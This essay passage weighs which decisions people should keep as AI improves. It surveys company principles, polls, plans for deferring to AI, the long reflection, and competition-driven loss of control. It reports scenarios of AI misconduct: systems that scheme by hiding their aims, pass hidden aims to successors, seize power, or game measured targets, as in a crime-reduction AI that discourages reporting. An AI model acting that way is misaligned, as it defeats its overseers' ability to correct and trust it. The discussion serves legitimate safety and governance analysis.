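Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and formerly advised the White House on AI, rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy" and wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities while they continue to direct their institutions. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) gives his own views, which he first presented in a lecture and which are not necessarily OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he objects to the AI industry's acceptance that machines will surpass people and increasingly run companies and governing bodies. Ball said insiders expect this because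 they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. Mowshowitz notes that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disowned the view, so "consensus" may be too strong a word.

Ball also thinks insiders overestimate how fast AI will displace people. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment and human disempowerment than we see. He has a point about speed, but employment figures don't show who makes the decisions, because a physician who confirms forty recommendations a day without reading the files still has a job.

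Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They want AI to "maximize human empowerment", and give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes their two principles in a short commentary of the same title (Downes, 2026). The first is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under the second, developers could pass each new capability threshold only after "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

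Both principles restrict what AI is able to do, presumably because people would struggle to control something far more capable than themselves, but neither mentions a decision. In another post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to naming a decision reserved for people. The Decoder quotes them as writing that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing", which Weizenbaum would have called choosing.

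Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if an operator halted a model halfway through moving a bank's records, the model would have to stop, even if it predicted that stopping would leave the records in a mess. Microsoft had not trained any model on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

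Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) in Catholic World News. He also warned that giving AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Oversight is a weaker requirement than it may seem, since it could cover a person who is only on the loop and approves nothing in advance.

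Teslo and Zhou object even to a benevolent AI ruler. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover to AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Zhou says he does not consent. He believes no good comes of anyone holding absolute power, and he refuses to outsource his own mind, or his society's, to a machine.

One of Zhou's examples has very low stakes. A friend used Claude to improve a speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue, which is an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible, in this case with software entering the moves. The friend had never speedrun the game before and had a world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou's reaction was that he didn't want this. Since the result was a world record, his objection must be to something other than the result.

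None of these people discusses the invented liver case, so the last column of the table applies their positions to it.

| Whose position | What stays with people | Could AI allocate the liver by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | The direction of companies, governments and other institutions | Probably, if people run the hospital and set its policy |
| OpenAI | Control of the future in general, through limits on AI's capability | Yes, if the model is within the limits |
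| Microsoft | The power to stop a model and to set its rules | Yes, if staff can stop it |
| Pope Leo XIV | Oversight of decisions about life, freedom and force | Only while a person oversees it |
| Teslo | Humanity's say over its own future, including whether to give it up | Probably, if the public had agreed |
| Zhou | Control of one's own mind and of one's society | Unclear; he objects to people giving up thinking, and not to every automated task |

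A government could fully comply with Microsoft's rules and OpenAI's two principles while AI made every decision in the country. It would need a working off switch and sufficiently limited models, but no human minister would have to decide anything. The Pope's and Ball's demands would rule that out, at least if the overseers and directors used their own judgement.

### Three places to draw the line

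A list of decisions reserved for humans needs a rule for what goes on it. The obvious criteria are the subject of the decision, the size of the stakes and whether anyone can undo the result, but they often select different decisions.

The Pope uses a decision's subject to determine whether it needs human oversight, as do some existing laws. Suppose a court puts a shoplifter under an evening curfew for two weeks. This restricts someone's freedom, so his rule would require a person to oversee the decision. The other two rules, based on stakes and reversibility, would leave it to AI because the stakes are modest and the court could lift the curfew the next day.

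A central bank's interest rate affects millions of mortgages and jobs, so a rule that reserved high-stakes decisions for humans would cover it. But setting the rate doesn't directly involve life, freedom or force, and the bank can change it again next month.

Suppose a parks department wants to fell a 300-year-old oak to straighten a footpath. Nobody's liberty depends on the tree and few people will ever hear about it, so only a rule about irreversible results would require a human to decide whether to fell it.

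Each rule also covers some cases that its supporters would probably prefer to exclude. An automatic brake makes a life-or-death decision in a fraction of a second, and hardly anyone would want it to wait for human approval. Small stakes can also add up, as when a welfare office makes ten million decisions worth $20 each, or $200 million in total. And waiting can be as irreversible as acting, since a donated liver becomes unusable if the hospital holds it until a committee can meet.

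Weizenbaum opposed using computers to replace human relationships that depend on respect, understanding or love, a rule based on subject matter. Separately, he warned against uses of computers with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it far easier for governments to listen in on conversations.

If humans keep only the major or irreversible decisions, someone also has to identify them. A large state makes far too many decisions for officials to check each one, so they might be tempted to let AI do the sorting. The AI would then decide which decisions humans make, and a systematic error there would matter more than an error in almost any single case. It would be easier for people to sort cases by subject, because a clerk can usually tell that a case involves prison much more easily than forecast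 whether its effects will be large or permanent.

### Reasons that would outlast a trustworthy AI

The best rule depends on why people want to reserve decisions. Four common reasons are insurance against misaligned AI, accountability, self-government and keeping human skill. To see how permanent these reasons are, suppose somebody proved that an AI was trustworthy, meaning that it was honest and competent and had good aims.

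Requiring a person to approve every irreversible act insures everyone else against an AI with hidden aims. This reason for human control would no longer apply if the AI were proven to have no hidden aims, though the proof would also have to cover the AI's successors and anyone who might tamper with them. Still, people who rely only on this reason favour human control for now, and should be willing to give it up later. OpenAI's second principle works this way, since it allows developers to proceed once safeguards are sufficient.

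If AI made every decision, some accountability would be lost. People hold officials to account partly to deter negligence and corruption, and a trustworthy AI would need no deterrent. But accountability also means that someone owes an explanation to the person who lost out and can put things right. The family of a patient who was passed over for a liver transplant may want that even if the choice was correct. A good AI could explain its decisions very well, and a hospital could pay compensation for the AI's mistakes, so the remaining reason to keep a human involved is the idea that a fellow human should answer for the decision. That idea supports giving a person real control over the decision as well as having them sign it.

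If people have a claim to run their own societies, they keep it even if AI would govern better, just as people in a well-run colony still have a claim to govern themselves. Philosophers disagree about where the claim to self-government comes from and how much it weighs against welfare. The claim is also awkward for anyone who wants decisions to stay human for good, because a self-governing people might vote to hand them over. It supports letting them hold that vote, but it also gives later generations a reason to object if the result binds them forever.

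Skill is harder to classify. Human skill is a backup in case the AI fails, and it would be worth much less as a backup once people knew that the AI was trustworthy, though even a trustworthy AI can lose electricity. Skill also matters to self-government, because voters and ministers can't govern well if they can no longer judge policies. Zhou values skill for its own sake, and thinks the only future worth building is one that lets people perfect themselves. But people can sometimes keep a skill without having the final say. A hospital could have its physicians rank the patients before they see the AI's ranking, and then follow the AI's.

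The case for keeping some decisions human permanently therefore rests mostly on self-government and, to a lesser extent, on accountability. But if AI allocated livers well enough to save fifty more lives a year than physicians do, physicians' claim to decide would have to be strong enough to justify losing those lives.

Defenders of human control can limit the harm it causes by reserving fewer and larger choices for people. In line with Weizenbaum's distinction, people could decide in public how much urgency and years of life should count in allocating livers, and change those weights when they wished, while AI scored the patients and offered the liver. This would still save most of the lives that better prediction can save. Much the same division would work for taxes, policing or interest rates, with people choosing the aims and AI working out how to reach them.

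The most persuasive version of the view has people choose the aims and AI choose the methods. But Bentham's Bulldog thinks people's gravest errors lie in their aims. Aims and methods are also hard to separate in practice. If a minister asks an AI to reduce crime without saying how much surveillance is acceptable, the AI will decide that for her.

### What the public wants

Most Americans appear to want people to stay in charge. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as successes. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% "want humans making all major decisions", 67% view "an AI-run future" negatively, and 59% reject living in "a world run by superintelligent AI". The wording is Teslo's summary of the answers. The phrase "all major decisions" separates decisions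 by how much is at stake, but it does not settle whether a decision still counts as human if a minister signs whatever the AI recommends.

Teslo calls the result a rejection of "AI gone right". If so, it fits the argument from self-government better than the argument from insurance, since the respondents turned down a future in which nothing had gone wrong. But some respondents may have doubted that a superintelligent ruler could be benign and said no because they pictured a harmful one. In the same poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, which suggests that many had concerns about AI beyond who governs.

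*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that asked a broader question. About 8 in 10 US adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The concern about control crosses party lines. The poll doesn't help much in choosing between the positions in the table, because nearly everyone who holds one of them could claim to want human control.

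Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't regard these majorities as decisive, since he expects people to resist the moral advice they most need. But for anyone who values self-government, the majorities matter in themselves, whether or not the public's view is wise, because handing over power against the wishes of two thirds of the public would not respect self-government. A majority against AI rule in 2026 is a reason not to impose it, but opinions can change, so it is weaker evidence of what people would want after living with such systems for twenty years.

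### From a wish to a mechanism

Mowshowitz replies to the companies that disown handover that "The Plan is No Plan." He thinks most of them know handover is unwanted, have no better solution, and fall back on pleasant phrases about doing something democratic. Downes reads OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Altman concedes part of this case, since he and Brockman both think it would be a "terrible idea" to put AI in charge, though they disagree about the dangers and how to guard against them, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian account of the same appearance, *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього*, adds that Altman said the real question is how to prevent a handover, given the pressure on OpenAI and what other companies might try. Brockman said that safeguards such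 as monitoring would need new technology.

A principle can be right before anyone knows how to carry it out. Weizenbaum had no enforcement plan either, beyond asking his colleagues to refuse certain work. But he wasn't building the machines he warned about, so it is fair to expect more from a company that is. A workable limit would need at least a way to measure AI's capability, a body with the authority to set the limit, and a way to make developers obey it.

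OpenAI has offered a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is:

exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. If it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other techniques make use of what this training produces. He published some of OpenAI's internal figures even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

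A shared measure would be useful, because a limit does little if every company measures it differently. But OpenAI's first principle is about capability relative to people, and perplexity is a poor guide to that. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even fairly small models of the time. By that standard, AI overtook people years ago, when it posed no threat to human control. Two models with the same perplexity may also differ a good deal in what they can do, if one developer is better at putting its model to use.

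The word "evolving" matters as much as the measure. Downes would be right if OpenAI could raise the limit whenever its models improved, but wrong if an outside body had to be satisfied with the safeguards first. The choice of that body therefore matters a great deal. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants an international body that could slow AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore instead proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

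Citizens' assemblies usually draw members by lot and give them time to question experts and deliberate. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The Irish state could put the question to voters and then change the law. A world assembly independent of all governments would have no state to carry out its decisions, unless several agreed beforehand to enforce them.

Enforcement is the least developed part of this case. As Mowshowitz describes his position, the computer scientist Boaz Barak would use AI to monitor and control other AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a more modest request for reports to government on how far AI companies have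 automated their own decision loops. Such reports wouldn't stop a handover, but they might help officials notice one under way. Microsoft would build obedience into the model, which works only if training reliably produces a model that accepts shutdown.

Ball (2026) begins *Introducing Intelligence Age* with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" could hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison's answer was to divide power among rival branches of government and give each the means and the motive to resist the others. A list of decisions reserved for humans would need similar defenders, people who lose something when AI takes a decision from them and are strong enough to prevent it. Today employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some of that strength. Ball admits that this might not last. He said that if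 autonomous AI companies started to outcompete human ones, society might have to abandon many "foundational tenets of liberalism".

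## Handing over in stages, or for a time

Some people think the important questions about a handover are when it happens and how long it lasts. They have two main plans, which are nearly opposite. In the first, AI takes charge early, deals with the most urgent dangers and may later give the decisions back. In the second, humans keep one very large decision, the final choice of what to value, and delay it until they have had a long time to think.

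### Deferring to AI in a hurry

The first plan appears in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. Its author thinks developers may soon have to leave the management of AI risk to AI. Deferring here means letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better-aligned successors, handling outside dangers such as rival AI projects and bioterrorism, and making strategic decisions. Full deference combines both of Kokotajlo's handoffs, because the AIs would decide nearly everything in these areas and people would be in serious trouble if the AIs turned out to want power for themselves.

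The author gives two reasons why this is hard to avoid. A project that keeps people in decisions that AI could make faster will fall behind projects that don't. And once AIs are capable enough, developers won't be able to control them against their will, so people will depend on the AIs' good behaviour even if humans formally make the decisions. The author says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and would much rather delay it, but thinks it is probably the best option left if nobody can. A pause of several decades, in which humans did the alignment research, might also be a good outcome, but the author expects it to be harder to reach.

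People could defer to AIs in stages. If the AIs were reliable at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later generation of AIs could take over. The author doesn't expect this division of labour to last, because human thinking would soon be too slow to compete.

The first AIs to take charge should be only slightly more capable than the job requires, which the Redwood author thinks means no smarter than the best human experts. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to be immensely superior to humans before they take on most decisions. The difference makes sense because he wants AIs to find moral truths, whereas the Redwood author wants them to get humanity through an emergency. Smarter AIs are more likely to scheme, hiding their own aims while appearing to cooperate. Their work is also harder to check, and they could seize power more easily. Expert-level AIs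 would be fast enough anyway, since they might run more than thirty times faster than people and so do a month's work in a day. They could then help decide whether to build anything smarter.

The plan can work only if the AIs are not scheming and are good at work that people can't check. People can time a program to check an AI's claim to have made it faster, but they have no such test for an AI's claim that its successor will stay honest after becoming much more intelligent. The author wants AIs wise enough to judge well when feedback is poor or absent. The author considers scheming a large part of the difficulty, but mostly assumes in the post that somebody has dealt with it separately.

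The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect. The author hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that start out good enough build wiser and better aligned successors, which then do the same. The author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to get into.

Staying in the basin takes extra work, which the author measures as a tax on progress. Suppose a company's AIs could reach the next level of capability in two months, and its rivals will need five. If the work of keeping the new AIs wise and aligned adds a 50% tax, the job takes three months and the company is still ahead. If the tax is 1,000%, which the author considers possible, the job takes 22 months and the rivals get there first. The AIs might then have to gain time, perhaps by reaching agreements with other countries.

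The author guesses that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead. This guess leaves out the chance of getting that good start, so the odds for the whole plan could be much lower.

People would keep the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The AIs would also stay *corrigible*, meaning they would accept correction from a group of humans or a human-run institution. The author gives part of the US government as an example, which would leave most of humanity relying on that institution as well as on the AIs.

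The plan needs a boundary between managing risk and choosing values, which would be hard to maintain. The author expects that AIs could buy time by coordinating with foreign adversaries, sabotaging them or campaigning for new policies. All of these affect how people govern Earth. In AI 2027, Safer-4's treaty with its Chinese counterpart managed risk, but it also settled who could overrule the AIs afterwards. An AI could leave every question about values formally open and still rule out most of the possible answers before anyone discussed them.

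### Modest aims and a way back

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* would deal with this problem by giving the AIs minimal goals and restricting them to conservative means. It argues that the AIs in charge won't be reliably aligned in every situation or at every level of capability, so they should avoid extreme methods. Ambitious projects, such as a vast industrial expansion or settling space, should wait until the AIs understand human values much better. But that understanding might take more technology and intelligence than conservative means allow, so the goals have to be modest too.

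An AI might learn what people value by simulating them or by working from scans of their brains, but a conservative AI would interview them instead, so the author expects people to be busy after a handover. The AIs would have to learn people's moral judgements, infer the values behind them and then look for a consensus among values that conflict, which the author expects to be "a complete mess". The hope is that getting through the handover can be done with a much rougher understanding of human values than running the universe would require.

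This author thinks progress might slow down within a couple of weeks of a handover. Many people assume it would speed up, since the usual reason for handing over is that events are moving too fast for humans. But AIs that cared about people would be frightened by a pace of progress that seemed likely to kill everyone. Human leaders would have had the same fear and failed to slow down, but AIs might be better at negotiating. They might also find it easier to trust one another, if each could inspect the other's code. Kokotajlo similarly argues that the United States and China might trust a suitably trained AI to keep a treaty, even if neither would trust the other's leaders to keep it.

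A reader objected that today's AIs are a poor fit for this idea, because developers train them rather than write them line by line, and even the AIs can't read their own intentions from the billions of numbers they consist of. The author also concedes that progress might become "wildly" faster. So the slowdown is only a possibility, but it suggests that AIs might be able to end a race that humans couldn't, which would be a reason for handover other than speed.

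After the emergency, the AIs might hand decisions back to humans. One unusual reason the author gives for expecting this is that AIs have a security weakness human ministers don't. A thief who stole a copy of an AI could test tricks on it until one worked, then use that trick on the AI in charge.

One reader replied that keeping human decision-making institutions in place, as the author advises, is necessary but not enough for returning decisions to humans, because an institution can continue to exist while its members lose the ability to do the work. Somebody would also have to settle in advance who gets the decisions back, because if the AIs chose the recipients, they would in effect be appointing the next government.

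AIs might keep a great deal of power even after a successful handback, as Turkey's army did after each return to civilian rule. If AIs gave every decision back but could retake control whenever they liked, they would have ended the decision handoff but not the trust handoff, because people would govern themselves only for as long as the AIs allowed it.

### Keeping the last choice

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, proposed the *long reflection*. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three stages. People should first reach safety, meaning that the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. They should then take as long as they need to work out what kind of future would be best, and only after that build it. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this reflection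 before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in humanity's values or spreading to other stars.

The long reflection would reserve only the decisions that no one could reverse. During it, AI could run hospitals, set interest rates and even draft laws, provided that people could change their minds later. It would also restrict humans. A president who wanted to send out thousands of spacecraft to found colonies under a permanent constitution would have to wait, even if every voter approved. Ord asks that people be confident enough about their general direction before each step that might be permanent, such as redesigning human biology, but he doesn't ask them to answer every moral question first.

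Bentham's Bulldog also wants a lot of moral reflection, but he would have AIs do most of it and then act on the results. In the long reflection, AIs could supply arguments, but humans would have to be persuaded before anything permanent happened. If he is right that people ignore the moral advice they most need, several centuries of debate might end with the same mistakes. But people have sometimes changed their minds about large moral questions over centuries. Most societies once accepted slavery, and hardly anyone defends it now.

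The main practical difficulty is getting everyone to wait. The economist Robin Hanson objected that a long reflection would need a central power strong enough to prevent unapproved changes everywhere, and that such a power would itself be dangerous. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem, since people might have to make some institutions permanent to keep their values open to change. He doubts that a true long reflection will ever happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

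AI might do the enforcing. The night-watchman AI that the Forethought visitor proposed would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, which is much of what a long reflection requires. The two plans could then run in sequence, with AIs taking charge during the emergency, making the world safe, and guarding it while people think. But an AI powerful enough to protect the debate could also influence it. If people came to accept its advice as readily as the Oversight Committee does in AI 2027, their conclusions might really be the AI's, even if it never gave an order.

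### Too early with trust, too late with decisions

People could get the timing wrong whichever plan they favour. Kokotajlo's draft includes a "hot take" from the AI Futures Project, which expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI to hand off trust too early and decisions too late. They would put AIs in a position to take over while the risk was still too high, and then insist on a human in the loop who mostly got in the way, long after AI had become better at the work.

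The same people could make both the reckless mistake and the overcautious one. Suppose in January, before anyone knows whether an AI is honest, a company lets it run the company's data centres and design its own successor. By June the AI could take over if it wanted to. It could also negotiate a treaty that would slow a dangerous arms race, but ministers insist on doing this themselves and the talks fail. The public then faces the danger of a powerful AI without the benefit of its judgement, which the group calls the "worst of both worlds".

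A plausible reason the errors would go together is that people notice one kind of handoff much more than the other. A company can hand off trust without anyone deciding to, by giving an AI access to one more system each week to save time. Handing off a major decision usually takes a job or a power visibly away from some official, who will resist. Voters who say they want humans to make all major decisions would also object to an AI finance minister sooner than to an AI that maintains the finance ministry's computers.

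The case against handing over too late is weaker than the case against handing over too early. Anyone who thinks that AIs might be scheming can agree that handing off trust early is dangerous. The case against handing over too late assumes that the AIs would decide well, and the group admits that it isn't confident about this. Like the charity's candidate for chief executive, an AI might be completely honest and still want different things from the people it serves. People would then be right to keep the decisions for themselves. Those who value self-government could argue for keeping them even if the AI shared their aims.

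Not everyone in AI safety agrees about the first half, either. The Redwood author commented on the draft that it might well be right to hand off trust while there was still a serious chance of scheming, if the alternatives were worse. The reply was friendly but firm: "Don't normalize handing off trust to untrustworthy AIs!" It added that such a handoff will probably happen anyway, but that this doesn't make it reasonable. The two agree on most of the facts, but the Redwood author is looking for the best move in a bad situation, while the other worries that planning for that situation makes it more likely.

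### What the AI companies intend

People at the leading AI companies will make some of these choices, and they disagree publicly about what they want. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that a view had become common inside Anthropic. Her unnamed sources said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. She also reported that an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

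Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. His position is close to the argument from self-government, and doesn't depend on AI being untrustworthy.

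He also distinguished letting AI govern society, which he called a terrible idea, from letting it carry out particular tasks. His examples of these tasks, reported by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) in *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI*, are driving cars, designing cancer drugs and writing software from start to finish. Even with tasks like these, he doesn't want to automate as much as possible. He thinks society may need to limit AI's role in building its own successors, and to slow or pause some uses of AI so that workers have time to adapt. People might also choose to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand and control what matters to them.

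Some of Amodei's earlier remarks fit this distinction better than others. Mills reports that in February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives depend on the result. If he had something like self-driving cars in mind, this is automation of a task. His remark that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to humans is harder to classify. The most awkward example is in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagined an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered this as one possibility among several and suggested that the AIs' choices could derive from human values. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. His post didn't address the earlier remarks,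 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Rival executives had already disagreed with the view that Mills described. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He complained that they repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate more and more work. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

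Mowshowitz thinks the original report was uncharitable because people will of course give AI some decisions, as he does when he codes with Claude. He finds Amodei's denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, and he doubts that Anthropic's management had fully approved it. Jan Leike's denial is also on record. Connor Williams replied that he doesn't believe Amodei. Even if handover is as mainstream among effective altruists as Williams thinks, that is weak evidence of what one executive intends.

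Anthropic's constitution, its published statement of how Claude should act and why, is better evidence of the company's position than an old slide. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows, but it considers giving them high-stakes power that people could never take back a much bigger step. It urges extreme caution about such decisions and says that "wherever possible, we want to avoid making them now". That rules out a deliberate early handover unless Anthropic sees no alternative. The word "now" leaves a later handover open, so the constitution is more permissive than Amodei's post, and both supporters of the long reflection and patient handoverists could accept it.

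The companies' conduct may matter more than their intentions. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues warn that the leading developers are already handing AI research over to AI. Their organisation, Apollo Research, had earlier defined AI handoff as humans giving AI systems significant decision-making power (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026), but this paper covers only research and development inside AI companies. Handoff there will be complete once AIs build their own successors and no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work. Pistillo and colleagues say the companies expect to reach this point in 2027 or 2028.

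Most of their figures come from the companies. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. The share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents do 5.7 workdays of work for every day a human researcher works. In one Anthropic project the AIs designed every experiment, and the company wrote that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played".

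These numbers show that people delegate a great deal of work to AI, but not that AI has taken over the most important decisions. When Claude "leads" a task, it completes most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the research the company measured. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues write that companies are increasingly handing off decisions about safety and which models to deploy. Their evidence better supports what they say later in the paper, that such decisions remain under human control and that decision-making is the least advanced part of the handoff.

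The danger they describe is the reverse of the Redwood author's basin. If an AI with hidden aims helps build its successor, it could pass those aims on to a system more capable of acting on them. This could happen without anyone giving AI political office. A company could sincerely oppose government by AI, as Amodei does, and still lose control of the systems it was building. OpenAI has acknowledged that careless automation of AI research "could result in humans losing practical control over AI development".

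Each company currently chooses what to publish about how far it has handed research over to AI, and how to measure it. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to be able to see this more clearly, and propose that a US government standards centre draw up a common report format. The reports would rate how autonomously AI works on each type of research task, from 0 to 5, and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. An average can hide such cases. If AI leads all the work in one of a company's twenty lines of research and none in the others, the overall figure might be only 5%. The reports would also state how much computing power AIs may use on experiments without asking anyone. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* similarly calls for companies to share information about automation publicly and for Congress to make some disclosures compulsory.

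The most useful part of the proposal may be a list from each company of the decisions it will never delegate, such as approving a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of AIs. The company would also have to report any case where an AI made one of them anyway. Outsiders could then compare a chief executive's promises with specific decisions. Anthropic has said it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI takes on more of its research, but it hasn't yet said which ones.

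## The claim that competition will push people out

Some people think that a world in which humans keep some decisions would be unstable. Once AI outperforms people, they expect anyone who reserves decisions for humans to fall behind rivals who delegate everything, and then either give those decisions to AI too or fail. If they are right, it hardly matters which decisions people ought to keep, because they won't manage to keep any important ones.

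### From convenience to competition

The idea reached a wide audience through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay reprinted a passage that had troubled Joy, from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning".

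Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more and more decisions "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones", rather than to give up power deliberately or have machines seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for humans to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people do keep control, he thinks a tiny elite will control the large systems and no longer need anybody else.

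A world government with no rivals could drift into the same dependence, one convenient step at a time. But it could also stop whenever it liked, by keeping trained staff in reserve and accepting some inefficiency. Competition makes stopping harder, and Joy found that part of the argument in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that robot industries in a completely free market would do the same to humans, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. He added that no market is completely free, and that governments could tax the robots and support people in style, "perhaps for a long while".

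*What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, tied the idea more closely to how developers build AI. In the first part, machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", which Christiano thinks could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might do so partly by discouraging people from reporting crimes. As the systems improve, it becomes harder to tell whether good figures reflect good results. In the second part, training produces some AI systems that try to expand their own influence, and the ones that succeed come to dominate.

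Christiano didn't think this was the most likely future. In the comments he wrote that in his median outcome, people solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe. But in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people might be unable to reverse mass delegation if they came to regret it. If they had handed the world's work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop them. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world", counting the AIs, would also oppose the reversal.

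*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which competition causes nearly everything that happens. Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated ones trade with one another because they close deals faster, and gradually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outsiders. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm to consumers in court. In one version, some countries relax their rules to attract these companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or become insignificant. Eventually the companies use up things that humans need and machines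 don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch's story ends the same way whether managers or engineers automate first, and whether or not the banks keep up. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler soon rejoins them. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away. A single company or country that reserves decisions for people is like the straggler, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure on everyone.

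Another of his stories shows how rivalry can make it pointless for humans to keep a decision. Two hostile countries each build a system to detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officers decide whether to retaliate, but they have public orders to do so whenever the system reports an attack. A false alarm starts a catastrophic war in both versions.

### Why institutions need people

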